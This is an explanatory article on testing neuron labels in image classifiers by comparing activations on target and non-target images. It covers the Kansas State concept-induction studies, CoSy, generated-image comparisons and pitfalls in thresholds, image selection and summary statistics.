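# Testing neuron explanations with target and non-target images

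## What the test asks of a neuron explanation

A neuron explanation is a short description of the inputs that make one unit of a neural network respond. For a network that classifies photographs, the description usually names something visible, such as a skyscraper, a pillow, or a pedestrian crossing. Researchers want such descriptions because the numbers inside a trained network mean nothing to a human reader on their own. Wrong descriptions often look plausible. One way to check a description is to collect new photographs, some that show the named thing and some that do not, run them through the network, and compare the unit's responses to the two sets.

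Each layer of an image network computes new numbers from those of the layer before, starting with pixel values and ending with a score for every class. A neuron is one unit of a layer. In a dense layer, where each unit takes input from every unit of the previous layer, a neuron produces one number per image, called its activation. Many layers end with a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Activations after a ReLU are therefore zero or positive, and many are exactly zero.

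Activations have no natural unit. A value of 4 is high for a neuron that never exceeds 5 but moderate for one that reaches 11, so researchers compare a neuron's activation on an image only with the same neuron's activations on other images, and often set thresholds as a share of its maximum. A neuron is said to "fire" on an image when its activation is above such a threshold.

An explanation assigns the neuron a label, which is a concept expressed in words. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats such an explanation as a human-readable approximation of the function that maps an image to the neuron's activation. On that view, a reader can tell from a good label which images produce a high activation and which do not. The label does not cover how later layers use the activation.

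The test checks whether images of the concept named in the explanation (target images) activate the neuron more than other images (non-target images) do. If the two sets produce similar activations, the explanation fails, no matter how well it seemed to fit the images that suggested it.

### Two directions of the claim

"This neuron detects crosswalks" can mean that the neuron fires when a crosswalk is present, or that a crosswalk is present when the neuron fires. Either claim can be true of a neuron without the other.

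Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, use two measures from information retrieval, recall and precision. Recall is the share of images with the concept on which the neuron fires. Precision is the share of the neuron's firings that occur on images with the concept. They argue that work on neuron labels has mostly looked at recall, and that recall is not enough because the practical aim is to infer from the activations what the network has found in an image. Suppose a neuron fires on every photograph that shows sky, and also on photographs of rivers and skyscrapers without sky. Its recall for "sky" is perfect, but someone who sees it fire cannot conclude much about whether the image shows sky. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler do not find such neurons surprising, because a network may well spread its information over groups of neurons that fire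 together.

Oikarinen and colleagues separate the two directions with a small example. It uses six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires only on the first three, so the right label is "pet".

| Label | Images with the concept that fire the neuron | Firing images that show the concept |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| cat | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| pet | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
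| animal | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 |

Only "pet" gets the maximum score in both columns. A label that is too narrow, such as "dog", gets it only in the middle column, and one that is too broad, such as "animal", gets it only in the right-hand column.

The Kansas State researchers treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, so the middle column is recall and the right-hand column is precision. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a predictor of the neuron. The arithmetic is the same, but the two terms are swapped, so their "precision" is the middle column. From here on, recall and precision have the Kansas State meaning.

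Precision is also harder to measure than recall, because it depends on how common the concept is. A researcher can measure how often a neuron fires on images without the concept, but this differs from the chance that a given firing is a mistake. Dalal and colleagues treat these as the same in their 2024 paper. They estimate that at most 12.4% of images without a buffet push a certain neuron above a fifth of its maximum, and wrongly infer that a "buffet" detection at that level is mistaken in at most about 12.4% of cases. If one image in a hundred showed a buffet, a neuron that fired on every buffet and on 12.4% of the other images would be wrong about 92% of the time it fired, with about 12 false firings for each true one. The estimate is still useful as a measure of how often the neuron fires on images without buffets.

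Comparing target with non-target images tests an explanation's recall directly, but for precision it provides only the rate at which non-target images activate the neuron. Calculating precision from that rate also requires an assumption about how common the concept is.

### The Kansas State set-up

Dalal, Sarker and colleagues at Kansas State University introduced the procedure in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023). They applied it to a scene classifier, a network that names the kind of place a photograph shows. Their photographs came from ADE20K, a collection of more than 27,000 images of 365 kinds of scene, with objects marked by annotators. The researchers kept ten classes: bathroom, bedroom, building facade, conference room, dining room, highway, kitchen, living room, skyscraper and street. These are mostly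 the classes with the most images, and the researchers deliberately included scenes that share objects.

They trained six standard convolutional networks on 6,187 of these images and kept ResNet50V2, which classified 86.5% of the validation images correctly. None of the other five exceeded 54%. Accuracy mattered only because a network that had learned little would have been a poor subject. They studied the 64 neurons of a dense layer near the output, choosing a late layer because earlier work had found that units near the input respond to lines, textures and colours, while later ones respond to things with everyday names.

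To find out what each neuron responds to, the researchers ran a further 1,370 ADE20K images through the trained network and recorded all 64 activations for each. According to the group's tutorial chapter, *Neurosymbolic Hidden Neuron Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues), these images were the classifier's test split, so the network had not trained on them. Fourteen of the 64 neurons gave zero for every image, which left 50 to label.

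### Where the label comes from

The labels come from concept induction, a search procedure based on formal logic. It takes a set of positive examples, a set of negative examples and background knowledge, and searches for a description that fits all the positives and none of the negatives. In the tutorial's example, a neuron that fires on cars, trucks and motorcycles but not on bicycles or pedestrians might get the label "motor vehicle". For each neuron, Dalal and colleagues find the highest activation across the 1,370 images. Images that reach at least 80% of it are the positives, and images at or below 20% are the negatives. They leave out the rest. The search program, ECII, works on the lists of objects that annotators recorded for each image, not on the pixels. Those objects are linked by exact name match to a hierarchy of about 2 million classes from Wikipedia. ECII returns a ranked list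 of descriptions, and the first becomes the neuron's label. Some labels join two concepts, such as "mountain, bushes", and apply only to images that contain both.

Dalal and colleagues use neuron 1 as a worked example. Its maximum activation over the 1,370 images was 10.90, so its positive images are those at 8.72 or above and its negative images are those at 2.18 or below. The top description was "cross_walk". Dalal and colleagues point out that some of the positive images may not contain a crosswalk, which suggests that the label is a guess about the neuron.

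The later steps don't depend on how the guess was made. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on the same network, also uses labels from the language model GPT-4 and from CLIP-Dissect, which matches neurons to common English words using a pre-trained image-and-text model.

### Why the old images cannot test the label

ECII ranks its descriptions by a coverage score. Write P for the positive images, N for the negative images and E for a candidate description. Then

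coverage(E) = (positives that fit E + negatives that do not fit E) / (all images in P and N).

A score of 1 means that the description sorts every image correctly. "cross_walk" scored 0.994 for neuron 1, but this is not strong evidence for the label, because all 50 labels in the 2023 paper scored above 0.96 and most of them later failed.

Neuron 60 got the label "paper_towels, jar" with a coverage of 0.999, but none of the 87 new images the researchers then retrieved for that label activated the neuron. Neuron 28 got "flooring, fluorescent_tube" with a coverage of 1.000, but only 38% of the new images activated it. The researchers count a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its target images activate the neuron, and 20 of the 50 labels met that standard. The median coverage, recomputed from the published table, is 0.995 both for those 20 labels and for the 30 that fell short. In this experiment,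 coverage is therefore almost no help in predicting which labels will be confirmed.

Neuron 1 is another example. Its third-ranked description, "bushes, bush", had a coverage of 0.993, 0.001 below "cross_walk", but fewer than half of the new images of bushes activated the neuron.

The formula is probably part of the reason. Few images come near a neuron's maximum activation, so the negatives tend to outnumber the positives. In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) had so many negatives that they had to drop some before passing the object lists to GPT-4, while they could pass the positive sets whole. With, say, 10 positives and 990 negatives, a description that fits no image scores 990/1,000, or 0.99. Any rare combination of objects starts from about that score and needs only a few chance matches among the positives to reach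 the top of the list. Coverage also leaves out every image in the middle range of activation, where a neuron's behaviour is likely to be least consistent.

The other part is overfitting. Although the 1,370 images were new to the classifier, ECII had chosen the label from about 2 million classes and their combinations because it fitted those images. We should therefore expect the label to fit them well whether or not it describes the neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues state the general rule that the data used to evaluate an explanation should not overlap with the data used to produce it.

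Coverage was less extreme on a second dataset, but not much more useful. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with a different network, InceptionV3, on ten scene categories from SUN2012. They confirmed 32 of 64 neurons, one of them again labelled "crosswalk". The lowest coverage among the 32 was 0.892, for "dish_rack", which passed the statistical test comfortably, while a neuron labelled "field" had a coverage of 0.976 and did not pass.

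### New images for neuron 1, and the order of the steps

Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for "cross_walk" and retrieved 233 pictures. They used 186 of them (80%) to decide whether to count the label as confirmed, and kept the other 47 for the statistical test. Neuron 1 activated for 165 of the 186 images, enough to confirm the label, and passed the statistical test with a z-score of −8.92. The 2023 text mistakenly describes the 47 images as a fifth of those 165; the 2026 journal version corrects this.

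Only labels that did well on their confirmation images go on to the statistical test. If the test reused those images, the results would be too favourable for labels that had passed by luck. Using separate images for the test removes that advantage. It does not remove biases in the search engine, since both sets of images come from the same search. If Google's results for "crosswalk" are mostly sunny streets with white stripes and parked cars, then both the set of 186 images and the set of 47 will have that bias.

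The full test of a label follows the steps below in order. The 2023 paper carries out the first three as its main procedure. The rest are needed to judge how strongly a positive result supports the label.

1. Collect new images, some that should show the concept and some that should not.
2. Screen the label by activation rate, the share of target images that activate the neuron, and drop it if the share is too low.
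3. Test the ranks: put the activations for target and non-target images in a single order and check whether the target images sit higher than chance would put them.
4. Measure the effect, since with enough images even a trivial difference passes a significance test.
5. Correct for the number of tests, because an experiment with dozens of neurons will produce some false positives by chance alone.
6. Try rival labels on the same neuron. A neuron that responds to roads in general would also pass a test for "cross_walk", provided that most of the non-target images were of kitchens and bathrooms.

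## Choosing the target and non-target images

The statistical steps do not check the two sets of images. If a quarter of the "crosswalk" pictures contain no crosswalk, or if the comparison pictures are blurrier or come from another kind of place, the rank test still produces a z-score, which does not show that anything is wrong. Researchers have taken target images from web searches, annotated datasets and image generators, and each source has different problems.

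### Web search

Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for each label and used a browser extension to download the top results. They kept only JPEG files, the format of ADE20K, and only pictures of at least 224 by 224 pixels, the size of the network's training images. For a joint label such as "mountain, bushes", they required results for both words. They describe a limit of 200 pictures per label, but their counts exceed it for five of the 20 confirmed labels. Among those 20, the counts range from 105 pictures for "road, car" to at least 265, the count for "flusher, soap_dish".

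A search takes almost no effort and works for any label that someone can type, but nobody has checked what the pictures show. Dalal and colleagues give examples of crosswalk pictures that failed to activate neuron 1. Most are computer-generated, unlike the photographs in ADE20K, and one shows mostly sky, with a sign as the only hint of a crossing. Ambiguous words probably cause errors too. "Slope", the confirmed label of neuron 18, is also a term in mathematics, so some of its pictures may be graphs.

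Target images that don't show the labelled concept usually make a good label look worse. Suppose a neuron fires on 95% of real crosswalks and on 29% of other images. If one search result in ten shows no crosswalk, the target activation rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 29%, or about 88%. If one in four shows none, the rate drops to about 79% and the label misses the 80% cut-off. Someone should therefore check the images before the test, without knowing the activations, because it is easy to find reasons to discard an image that spoiled the result.

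Search engines also tend to return clear, typical pictures. Their results change over time, so a team that wants others to be able to repeat its test has to save the images.

### Annotated datasets

With a dataset such as ADE20K, a researcher can use the existing annotations to find images with crosswalks, and those images resemble the network's training images. The researcher only has to leave out the images that suggested the label.

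A dataset covers only the things its annotators named. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) point out in *CoSy* that newer labelling methods can describe a neuron in any words, which makes it hard to collect real images for every description. Labels that combine two objects have a similar problem, because few images may contain both.

Missing annotations are a bigger problem than wrong ones. An image marked as showing a crosswalk almost certainly shows one, but an unmarked image may show one that the annotator overlooked. Suppose 300 of 1,000 street images show a crosswalk and annotators marked 240 of them. The 760 unmarked images then include 60 with crosswalks, about 8%, and the test would wrongly treat all 60 as non-targets. Even an annotated dataset may therefore need more human work before it can be used in this test. In 2024, the Kansas State group had crowd workers re-annotate 1,050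 images from ADE20K.

### Generated images

CoSy (Concept Synthesis) produces the target images with a text-to-image model. Kopf and colleagues append each label to a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of" and generate 50 images with Stable Diffusion XL. The non-target images are real photographs, usually from the validation set of the dataset the network was trained on. Generating the target images for three labels took about 12 minutes on three graphics processors. At that speed, 50 labels would take about three hours and twenty minutes.

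In 2024, Kopf and colleagues ran several checks on the pictures generated by two models of that time, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade. In one check they took 50 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted mostly by object, and generated 50 pictures per class with each of five prompts. They then compared the generated pictures with real ones of the same class, using CLIP to turn each picture into a list of numbers and measuring similarity as the cosine between two lists (1 means the same direction). The close-up prompt with Stable Diffusion XL did best, at 0.72, and a prompt asking for a painting got 0.64. The other photographic prompts were within about 0.02 of the best, a small gap given a standard deviation of 0.08. On Places365, a collection of scenes, the best figure was only 0.64, so whole scenes seem to be harder to imitate than single objects. A plain "photo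 of" prompt worked slightly better there than a close-up.

The test depends more on how the network responds to a picture than on how the picture looks, so Kopf and colleagues ran real and generated pictures of the same classes through four ImageNet networks. They recorded the output neuron for each class, whose correct label is known. The generated pictures activated these neurons slightly more than the real ones did, but the two distributions overlapped heavily. They also scored output neurons with generated pictures of randomly chosen classes. The chance that such a picture activated the neuron more than a control photograph averaged 0.44 to 0.49, depending on the network, compared with 0.98 or 0.99 for pictures of the right class. This suggests that pictures don't raise activations merely by being generated, since the random classes would then have scored well above 0.5.

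A generator can still fail on a particular label. Kopf and colleagues found that descriptions such as "white areas", "nothing" or "similar patterns" are hard to draw, so a low score may reflect the generator's limits as well as a bad label. They also found that a generator's pictures of one concept can be too alike. With the close-up prompt, two pictures of the same ImageNet class had an average similarity of 0.89 for Stable Diffusion XL and 0.94 for Stable Cascade. Fifty such pictures probably test a label less thoroughly than 50 varied photographs would.

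### Non-target images that show the concept

For each neuron, Dalal and colleagues used the pictures they had retrieved for the other labels as non-target images, rather than collecting a separate set. In the statistical test, neuron 1's non-target images were the test pictures for the other confirmed labels. Their counts add up to 666 pictures, or 627 if the 39 skyscraper pictures that appear under two neurons are counted only once.

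Using the pictures for other labels as non-target images takes no extra work, but some labels overlap in meaning. Neuron 0 has the label "building", and its non-target pool includes the pictures for "skyscraper" and "edifice, skyscraper". Skyscrapers are buildings, so if neuron 0 detects buildings, these pictures should activate it, and the test would count their activations against the label.

The size of the damage depends on how much of the pool shows the concept. Call that share c. Let T be the rate at which pictures with the concept activate the neuron, and N the rate for pictures without it. If the misplaced pictures behave like the targets, then

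observed non-target rate = c × T + (1 − c) × N,

and the observed gap between target and non-target pictures is (1 − c) × (T − N). With T at 80%, N at 40% and a quarter of the pool misplaced, the non-target rate rises to 50% and the gap shrinks from 40 points to 30. A smaller gap is harder to tell from chance, especially with few target pictures, so a true effect can go undetected. The loss is greater if the misplaced pictures activate the neuron even more than the targets do, as skyscrapers might for a building detector.

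"Building" was the only one of the 20 confirmed labels that failed the statistical test in the 2023 paper. It had only 42 target pictures, which activated neuron 0 in 81% of cases, compared with 73% for its non-target pictures. The published counts don't support skyscrapers as the explanation. Counting each picture once, 84 of the 632 pictures in the pool (13%) carry a skyscraper or edifice label. By the formula above, removing them would widen the gap only from about 7.5 points to 8.7.

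Photographs of roads and crosswalks often show buildings too. But even if all 150 pictures for "road", "road, car", "cross_walk" and "central_reservation" do, and every one of them and every skyscraper picture activated the neuron, about 58% of the remaining 398 pictures must also have activated it to produce the published rate. Most of these remaining pictures show indoor things such as night tables, teapots and toilet parts. The neuron therefore responds to much besides buildings, and removing pictures that contain buildings from the non-target set would probably not have improved the label's result much.

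Other overlapping labels passed easily. "Skyscraper" passed for neurons 22 and 54 although both pools contained buildings and edifices, and "road" passed although its pool contained crosswalks and cars on roads. Overlap makes the test less sensitive, but a label can still pass if the effect is strong.

Non-target images that show the tested concept matter little when the pool is large and varied. Kopf and colleagues repeated their check on output neurons after removing the correct class from the control photographs, and the scores for correct labels hardly changed. In a balanced set of 1,000 classes, one class is only 0.1% of the pool. A researcher with 20 labels, several of them about streets and tall buildings, should compare the labels in advance and drop from each pool the pictures whose label is a synonym of the tested one, a kind of it, or a part that normally comes with it. It also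 helps to look at the remaining pictures, since a search term doesn't name everything in a picture.

### Random pictures, same scenes and near misses

A pool without any crosswalks can still be too easy if it consists mostly of indoor scenes.

Non-target pictures that are easy to distinguish from the target can provide little evidence for an explanation, as the 2023 figures for neuron 1 show. About 29% of its non-target pictures activated it, against 91% of the crosswalk pictures. The pool of 627 non-target pictures included 103 retrieved for "road", "road, car" and "central_reservation". If the neuron had fired on all 103 and on only 15% of the rest, the overall rate would still have been 29%. The published rate is therefore compatible with a neuron that responds to crosswalks and other stretches of road alike. Some of the non-target pictures that activated neuron 1 came from searches for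 fire hydrants, central reservations and roads with cars, and Dalal and colleagues suspected that other parts of the road had triggered it. Several of those pictures also showed bushes or plants.

Non-target images can vary in how close they are to the concept. Random images show how often the neuron fires in general. Same-scene images show the usual surroundings without the object, such as streets without a crosswalk. A neuron that responds only to streets will respond to them and the targets alike. Near misses contain features that someone could mistake for the concept, such as white stop lines at junctions, painted stripes in bus lanes, or marked bays in car parks. If a neuron fires on crosswalks but stays low on near misses, its label is much better supported.

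Near misses take more work, because someone has to think of them and confirm that the concept is absent. They also cannot replace random images, because a pool of near misses will exaggerate how often a firing would be mistaken in ordinary use. Estimating that rate requires a pool that resembles ordinary use. It is best to keep the two pools separate and report a result for each.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses a far more demanding control set, the 50 real ImageNet images that activate the neuron most. It tests feature visualizations, which are artificial images optimised to show what a neuron responds to, rather than verbal labels. Over 90 neurons, the chance that one of its artificial images activated the neuron more than one of the 50 real images averaged 0.56, compared with 0.31 and 0.26 for two older visualization methods. Görgün and colleagues describe this as CoSy's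 set-up, but CoSy used ordinary validation photographs as controls, so the 0.56 is not comparable with the 0.98 that CoSy gave to correct labels.

The neuron's 50 most activating images would be a poor control set for testing a label. If "crosswalk" is right, most of them will show crosswalks and will activate the neuron more than ordinary crosswalk pictures do, so a correct label would fail the test. But the same images are useful for finding near misses. Any that clearly lack the concept are strong evidence against the neuron being a detector of that concept, and they suggest what else to put in the pool.

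### Matched sets and paired images

Two sets match if they have the same mix of scenes, styles and sources. Forty street photographs with crosswalks and 40 without can match in this sense although no picture in one set corresponds to any particular picture in the other. Paired images do correspond. The usual example is a photograph and a copy from which an editing program has removed the object. (Edited copies can also help to isolate what causes a response.)

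Paired images and matched sets need different analyses. Suppose three target images give activations of 2, 5 and 9, and their edited copies give 1, 4 and 8. The activation dropped in every pair. If the researcher ignores the pairing and compares every target with every copy, the target is higher in only six of nine comparisons, because activations differ more between photographs than between a photograph and its copy. Paired images need a paired method such as the signed-rank test, which uses the difference within each pair, while the Mann–Whitney test is for independent sets. Lining up matched sets in an arbitrary order and treating them as pairs is also a mistake.

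### Photographs and their generated counterparts

Pairing photographs with generated images lets researchers test whether the generated ones are a fair substitute. Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026), in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, retrained the InceptionV3 network from the group's SUN2012 experiment and confirmed labels for 25 of its 64 neurons. They then generated two counterparts for each of 793 real test images.

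Stable Diffusion XL generated one counterpart from text alone, which named the scene and the objects that annotators had marked in the photograph. An older version of Stable Diffusion generated the other from both text and the photograph, with a setting that kept most of the photograph's layout. Sen Sarma and colleagues ran all the pictures through the same network and compared the 64 activations within each pair.

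Their effect size is the rank-biserial correlation. To calculate it, they rank the pairs by the size of the difference, add up the ranks of the pairs in which the real image had the higher value, subtract the sum of the other ranks, and divide by the sum of all the ranks. The result is 1 if the real image is higher in every pair and 0 if the two sums are equal. The table gives 95% intervals for the average difference (real minus generated), calculated by repeatedly resampling the pairs.

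| Compared within each pair | From text: effect size (interval) | From photograph and text: effect size (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of active neurons | 0.199 (0.33 to 0.76) | 0.362 (0.57 to 1.01) |
| Number of active neurons with confirmed labels | 0.292 (0.29 to 0.70) | 0.418 (0.46 to 0.88) |
| Activation of neurons whose label matches a marked object | 0.423 (0.62 to 0.87) | 0.664 (1.08 to 1.32) |
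| Activation of labelled neurons that fired strongly on the photograph | 0.987 (2.46 to 2.85) | 0.969 (2.33 to 2.83) |
| Number of strongly firing neurons that still fire strongly | 1.000 (1.81 to 2.16) | 1.000 (1.77 to 2.12) |

In every row, generated pictures tended to activate the neurons less than real images did. The third row is the most useful for testing labels because it covers neurons whose concept should be present in both the real and the generated picture. The real image gave the higher activation in 66% of these comparisons when the generated picture was made from text, and in 74% when it was made from the photograph and text.

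The effect sizes of 1.000 in the last row are uninformative because of how Sen Sarma and colleagues counted neurons. They took only the neurons that fired strongly on the photograph, meaning at 80% or more of their maximum over the real images, and counted how many of these also fired strongly on the counterpart. The second count could therefore never exceed the first. The averages behind the row are more informative. A photograph had 0.80 strongly firing neurons on average, of which 0.06 still fired strongly for the picture made from text and 0.16 for the one made from the photograph and text.

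The effect sizes of 0.987 and 0.969 have a related problem. They come from 244 and 249 comparisons, each included because the neuron had fired strongly on the real image. Regression to the mean would produce a drop even if generated pictures were perfect substitutes. How strongly a neuron fires depends partly on the concept and partly on details such as framing, texture and light. The cases above the 80% line are disproportionately those in which the details happened to raise the activation. A second picture of the same content has different details, which on average don't raise it, so the activation tends to be lower. The third row does not have this problem because the annotations determined which neurons to compare.

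Another experiment by Sen Sarma and colleagues shows the effect of the selection. They replaced the generated pictures with slightly damaged copies of the photographs and repeated the analysis.

| Second picture in the pair | Effect size, neurons chosen by label | Effect size, neurons chosen for firing strongly |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG copy, medium compression | −0.069 | 0.504 |
| Mildly blurred copy | 0.034 | 0.601 |
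| Moderately blurred copy | 0.205 | 0.691 |
| Generated from text | 0.423 | 0.987 |
| Generated from photograph and text | 0.664 | 0.969 |

Compressing the photographs did not lower the activation of neurons chosen by label, but it did lower the activation of neurons chosen because they had fired strongly on the original, with an effect size of 0.504. Regression to the mean would produce such a drop. Sen Sarma and colleagues instead interpret it as a sign that strongly activated neurons are sensitive to loss of image quality, and both explanations may be true. To test for regression to the mean, one could select neurons that fire strongly on the compressed copies and then measure their activation on the originals. If activation were lower on the originals, the selection would be responsible.

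A generated picture changes many more details than compression does, so regression to the mean should also be stronger. Subtracting 0.504 from 0.987 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of generation. A second real photograph with the same scene and objects would be a better comparison, but the study has no such pairs.

Even the effect sizes of 0.423 and 0.664 need some care. The larger one comes from pictures that the generator visibly distorted, especially when the photograph had a low resolution. For pictures made from text, the comparison assumes that every object in the prompt appeared. The published prompt also asks for an "interior" whatever the scene, although the network's labels include "skyscraper" and "snowy_mountain". This wording cannot explain all the results, since the two confirmed neurons with the largest average drops had the labels "shower_curtain" and "bidet", both found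 indoors. The 890 and 885 comparisons came from 793 photographs, so some photographs were used for several neurons, and the intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

Sen Sarma and colleagues also left out comparisons with an activation of zero, which probably made the drop look smaller than it was. With JPEG copies, 966 comparisons by label remained, about 75 to 80 more than with generated pictures. In most of the missing cases, the generated picture presumably did not activate the neuron.

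They repeated the study with 1,370 ADE20K images, the ResNet50V2 network and a second generator, FLUX.1. For neurons chosen by label, pictures made from text gave effect sizes of 0.568 with Stable Diffusion and 0.523 with FLUX.1. Pictures made from the photograph and text gave only 0.186 and 0.211, although they had shown the larger drop on SUN2012. The effect therefore has the same direction across these settings, but its size varies a good deal with the dataset and the way the pictures are made.

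This seems to contradict Kopf and colleagues, who found slightly higher activations for generated pictures, but the two experiments differ. Kopf and colleagues generated close-ups of single objects and looked at output neurons, while Sen Sarma and colleagues generated scenes full of objects and looked at a hidden layer. A clear close-up may well be an easier example of its class than an average photograph, whereas a bidet in a generated bathroom may be small, distorted or missing.

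If all target images are generated and all non-target images are photographs, a difference in activation could come from the concept or from the source of the images. Generation could lower the activations enough for a correct label to fail, or raise them enough for a wrong one to pass. Generating the non-target images with the same model and the same style of prompt addresses this problem.

### How to match the two sets

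With photographs, too, the two sets should differ as little as possible apart from the concept. The following procedure comes reasonably close to this for a label such as "crosswalk".

1. Write down what counts as showing the concept, for instance that painted crossing marks are visible on the ground. A crossing sign alone does not count.
2. Collect candidates for both sets from the same source, with the same limits on format and size. On a search engine, this means searching for street scenes both with and without crosswalks.
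3. Have someone who does not know the activations record, for each picture, whether it shows the concept, what kind of scene it is, and whether it is a photograph, a drawing or a computer-generated image. Remove duplicates and unclear cases.
4. Group the target images by scene, style and source, and draw the same number of non-target images from each group. If 30 of 40 targets are daytime photographs of city streets and 10 are night photographs, the non-targets should have the same 30 and 10.
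5. Compare resolution and sharpness in the two sets. Moderate blur was enough to lower the activation of labelled neurons in the 2026 study, so a blurrier non-target set could make a label look better than it is.
6. Fix both sets before running them through the network, and keep a separate pool of random images for the overall rate of firing.

If a group has no suitable non-target images, the researcher should drop its target images as well or report them separately. Sometimes nearly every group lacks suitable non-target images because the concept and the scene almost always appear together. City streets without buildings are rare, and a photograph of a shower stall is nearly always a photograph of a bathroom. For such labels, photographs alone may not be enough to show whether the neuron responds to the object or to the place.

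## Activation rates, means and medians

Once both sets of images are fixed, the researcher runs them through the network and gets two lists of activations for the neuron, one for the target images and one for the non-target images. The simplest way to compare the lists is to count the activations above some threshold t:

target activation rate at t = (target images with an activation above t) / (all target images)

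non-target activation rate at t = (non-target images with an activation above t) / (all non-target images)

The Kansas State papers call these rates TLA (target label activation) and Non-TLA. Both rates describe the same neuron at the same threshold, but on different images. Raising the threshold t cannot increase either rate, so a published rate means little without its threshold.

### The 80% rule

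Dalal and colleagues require a target activation rate of at least 80% to confirm a label, a cut-off they describe as ad hoc. The number of confirmed labels depends heavily on this cut-off. According to their 2023 table, 20 labels pass at 80%, but 24 would pass at 75% and only 12 at 90%.

Labels near the cut-off pass or fail partly by luck. "Teapot, saucepan" passed because 88 of 108 pictures activated neuron 30, while "skyscraper, river" failed because only 87 of 112 activated neuron 26. With about 110 pictures, a rate near 80% has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points, as large as the difference between these two labels' rates. In the SUN2012 study, Sen Sarma and colleagues confirmed four labels at exactly 80% (64 of 80 pictures), and three of them fell below 80% on the held-back pictures.

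A more serious weakness is that the rule ignores the non-target rate. It would confirm every label for a neuron that fired on every image. Neuron 43 comes close, firing on 85% of its non-target images. The rule confirms "central_reservation" for it with a target rate of 95.5%, and would also confirm "mountain", at 99.4%. But the rule rejected "fire_escape" for neuron 23, which fired on 61.1% of target images and only 18.3% of non-target images. That gap of 43 points is wider than the gap for 12 of the 20 confirmed labels. Only confirmed labels go on to the statistical test, so "fire_escape" was not tested.

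### Neuron 1 on the held-back pictures

For neuron 1, Dalal and colleagues had kept back 47 crosswalk pictures, of which 43 activated the neuron.

| Measure | Crosswalk pictures | Non-target pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Activation rate | 91.49% | 28.94% |
| Mean activation | 4.17 | 0.67 |
| Median activation | 4.13 | 0.00 |

All three measures favour the label. But the table also shows that something is wrong with the published definition of "activates".

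### Which threshold the papers used

According to the 2023 paper, a picture activates a neuron if it produces at least 80% of the neuron's maximum activation. For neuron 1, that threshold would be 8.72. If 91.49% of the crosswalk pictures had reached it, their median activation would be at least 8.72, and their mean would be at least about 8.0 (0.9149 × 8.72) even if the rest had produced zero. The actual median is 4.13 and the mean is 4.17.

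A threshold of zero fits the data. Seven of the 20 confirmed labels have a non-target rate below 50%, and the same seven have a non-target median of 0.00. We would expect this if the rate counts every activation above zero, because the median is then zero whenever fewer than half of the images activate the neuron. The medians in the SUN2012 study follow the same pattern.

The 2024 error-margin study by Dalal and colleagues shows that the 2023 activation rates count pictures that activate a neuron above 0, not above 80% of its maximum. The study lists activation rates under the heading "above 0", and for 17 of the 20 confirmed labels the target and non-target rates both match the 2023 figures to the third decimal. Neuron 43 has a non-target rate of 84.97% in both papers, but in the 2024 paper only 2.91% of non-target pictures exceed 60% of its maximum. Any picture above 80% of the maximum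 is also above 60%, so 84.97% cannot be the share above 80%.

*Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, the 2026 journal article by Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, corrects this only in part. The figure 8.72 no longer appears in the description of the test of neuron 1. However, the captions of the label tables still refer to 80% of the maximum, while the error-margin table gives the same values as rates above zero. The mistake may have arisen because 80% of the maximum is also the cut-off for the positive images used to suggest a label.

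Under the true threshold, "confirmed" means that at least 80% of the target pictures produced some response, however small. This is a weaker claim than the 2023 text suggests.

The wording of the SUN2012 study has a different problem. Sen Sarma and colleagues define the non-target rate as the share of "those same images" (the target images) in which a different neuron activates. That would measure how other neurons respond to crosswalks, not how the crosswalk neuron responds to other images.

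The published non-target rates don't fit this definition. Six neurons in the study have the label "snowy_mountain". If each rate came from the other 63 neurons' responses to the same snowy mountain pictures, the six rates would be almost identical, because any two would share all the pictures and nearly all the neurons. Instead, they range from 39.7% to 67.6% on the held-back pictures. The study therefore almost certainly used the usual definition, which also matches its description of the statistical test.

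### What the mean and the median hide

Because of the ReLU, a neuron's activation is often exactly zero for a large share of unrelated images. If more than half of the activations in a list are zero, the median is zero whatever the others are. About 71% of neuron 1's non-target images produced zero activation, so their median would be 0.00 even if the other 29% had all reached the neuron's maximum.

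The median is a poor measure of how neurons respond to non-target pictures. Neurons 41 and 51 both have a non-target median of 0.00, but neuron 41 fires on 15% of its non-target pictures and neuron 51 on 48%.

The mean uses every activation, but it mixes how often a neuron fires with how strongly it fires. Neuron 1's non-target mean of 0.67 could come from weak responses to many pictures. It could also come from 6% of the pictures at the maximum of 10.90 and zeros for the rest. When the threshold is zero, a reader can separate the two parts, because

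mean activation = activation rate × mean activation of the pictures that fire the neuron.

The next table applies this to four neurons. The "mean when firing" column is calculated from the published means and rates. Each cell gives the target value first and the non-target value second.

| Neuron and label | Activation rate | Mean | Mean when firing | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, cross_walk | 91.5% / 28.9% | 4.17 / 0.67 | 4.6 / 2.3 | 4.13 / 0.00 |
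| 41, open_fireplace, coffee_table | 80.7% / 15.1% | 2.03 / 0.14 | 2.5 / 0.9 | 2.12 / 0.00 |
| 43, central_reservation | 97.5% / 85.4% | 7.43 / 3.71 | 7.6 / 4.3 | 8.08 / 3.60 |
| 18, slope | 91.4% / 68.9% | 1.59 / 1.37 | 1.7 / 2.0 | 1.44 / 1.00 |

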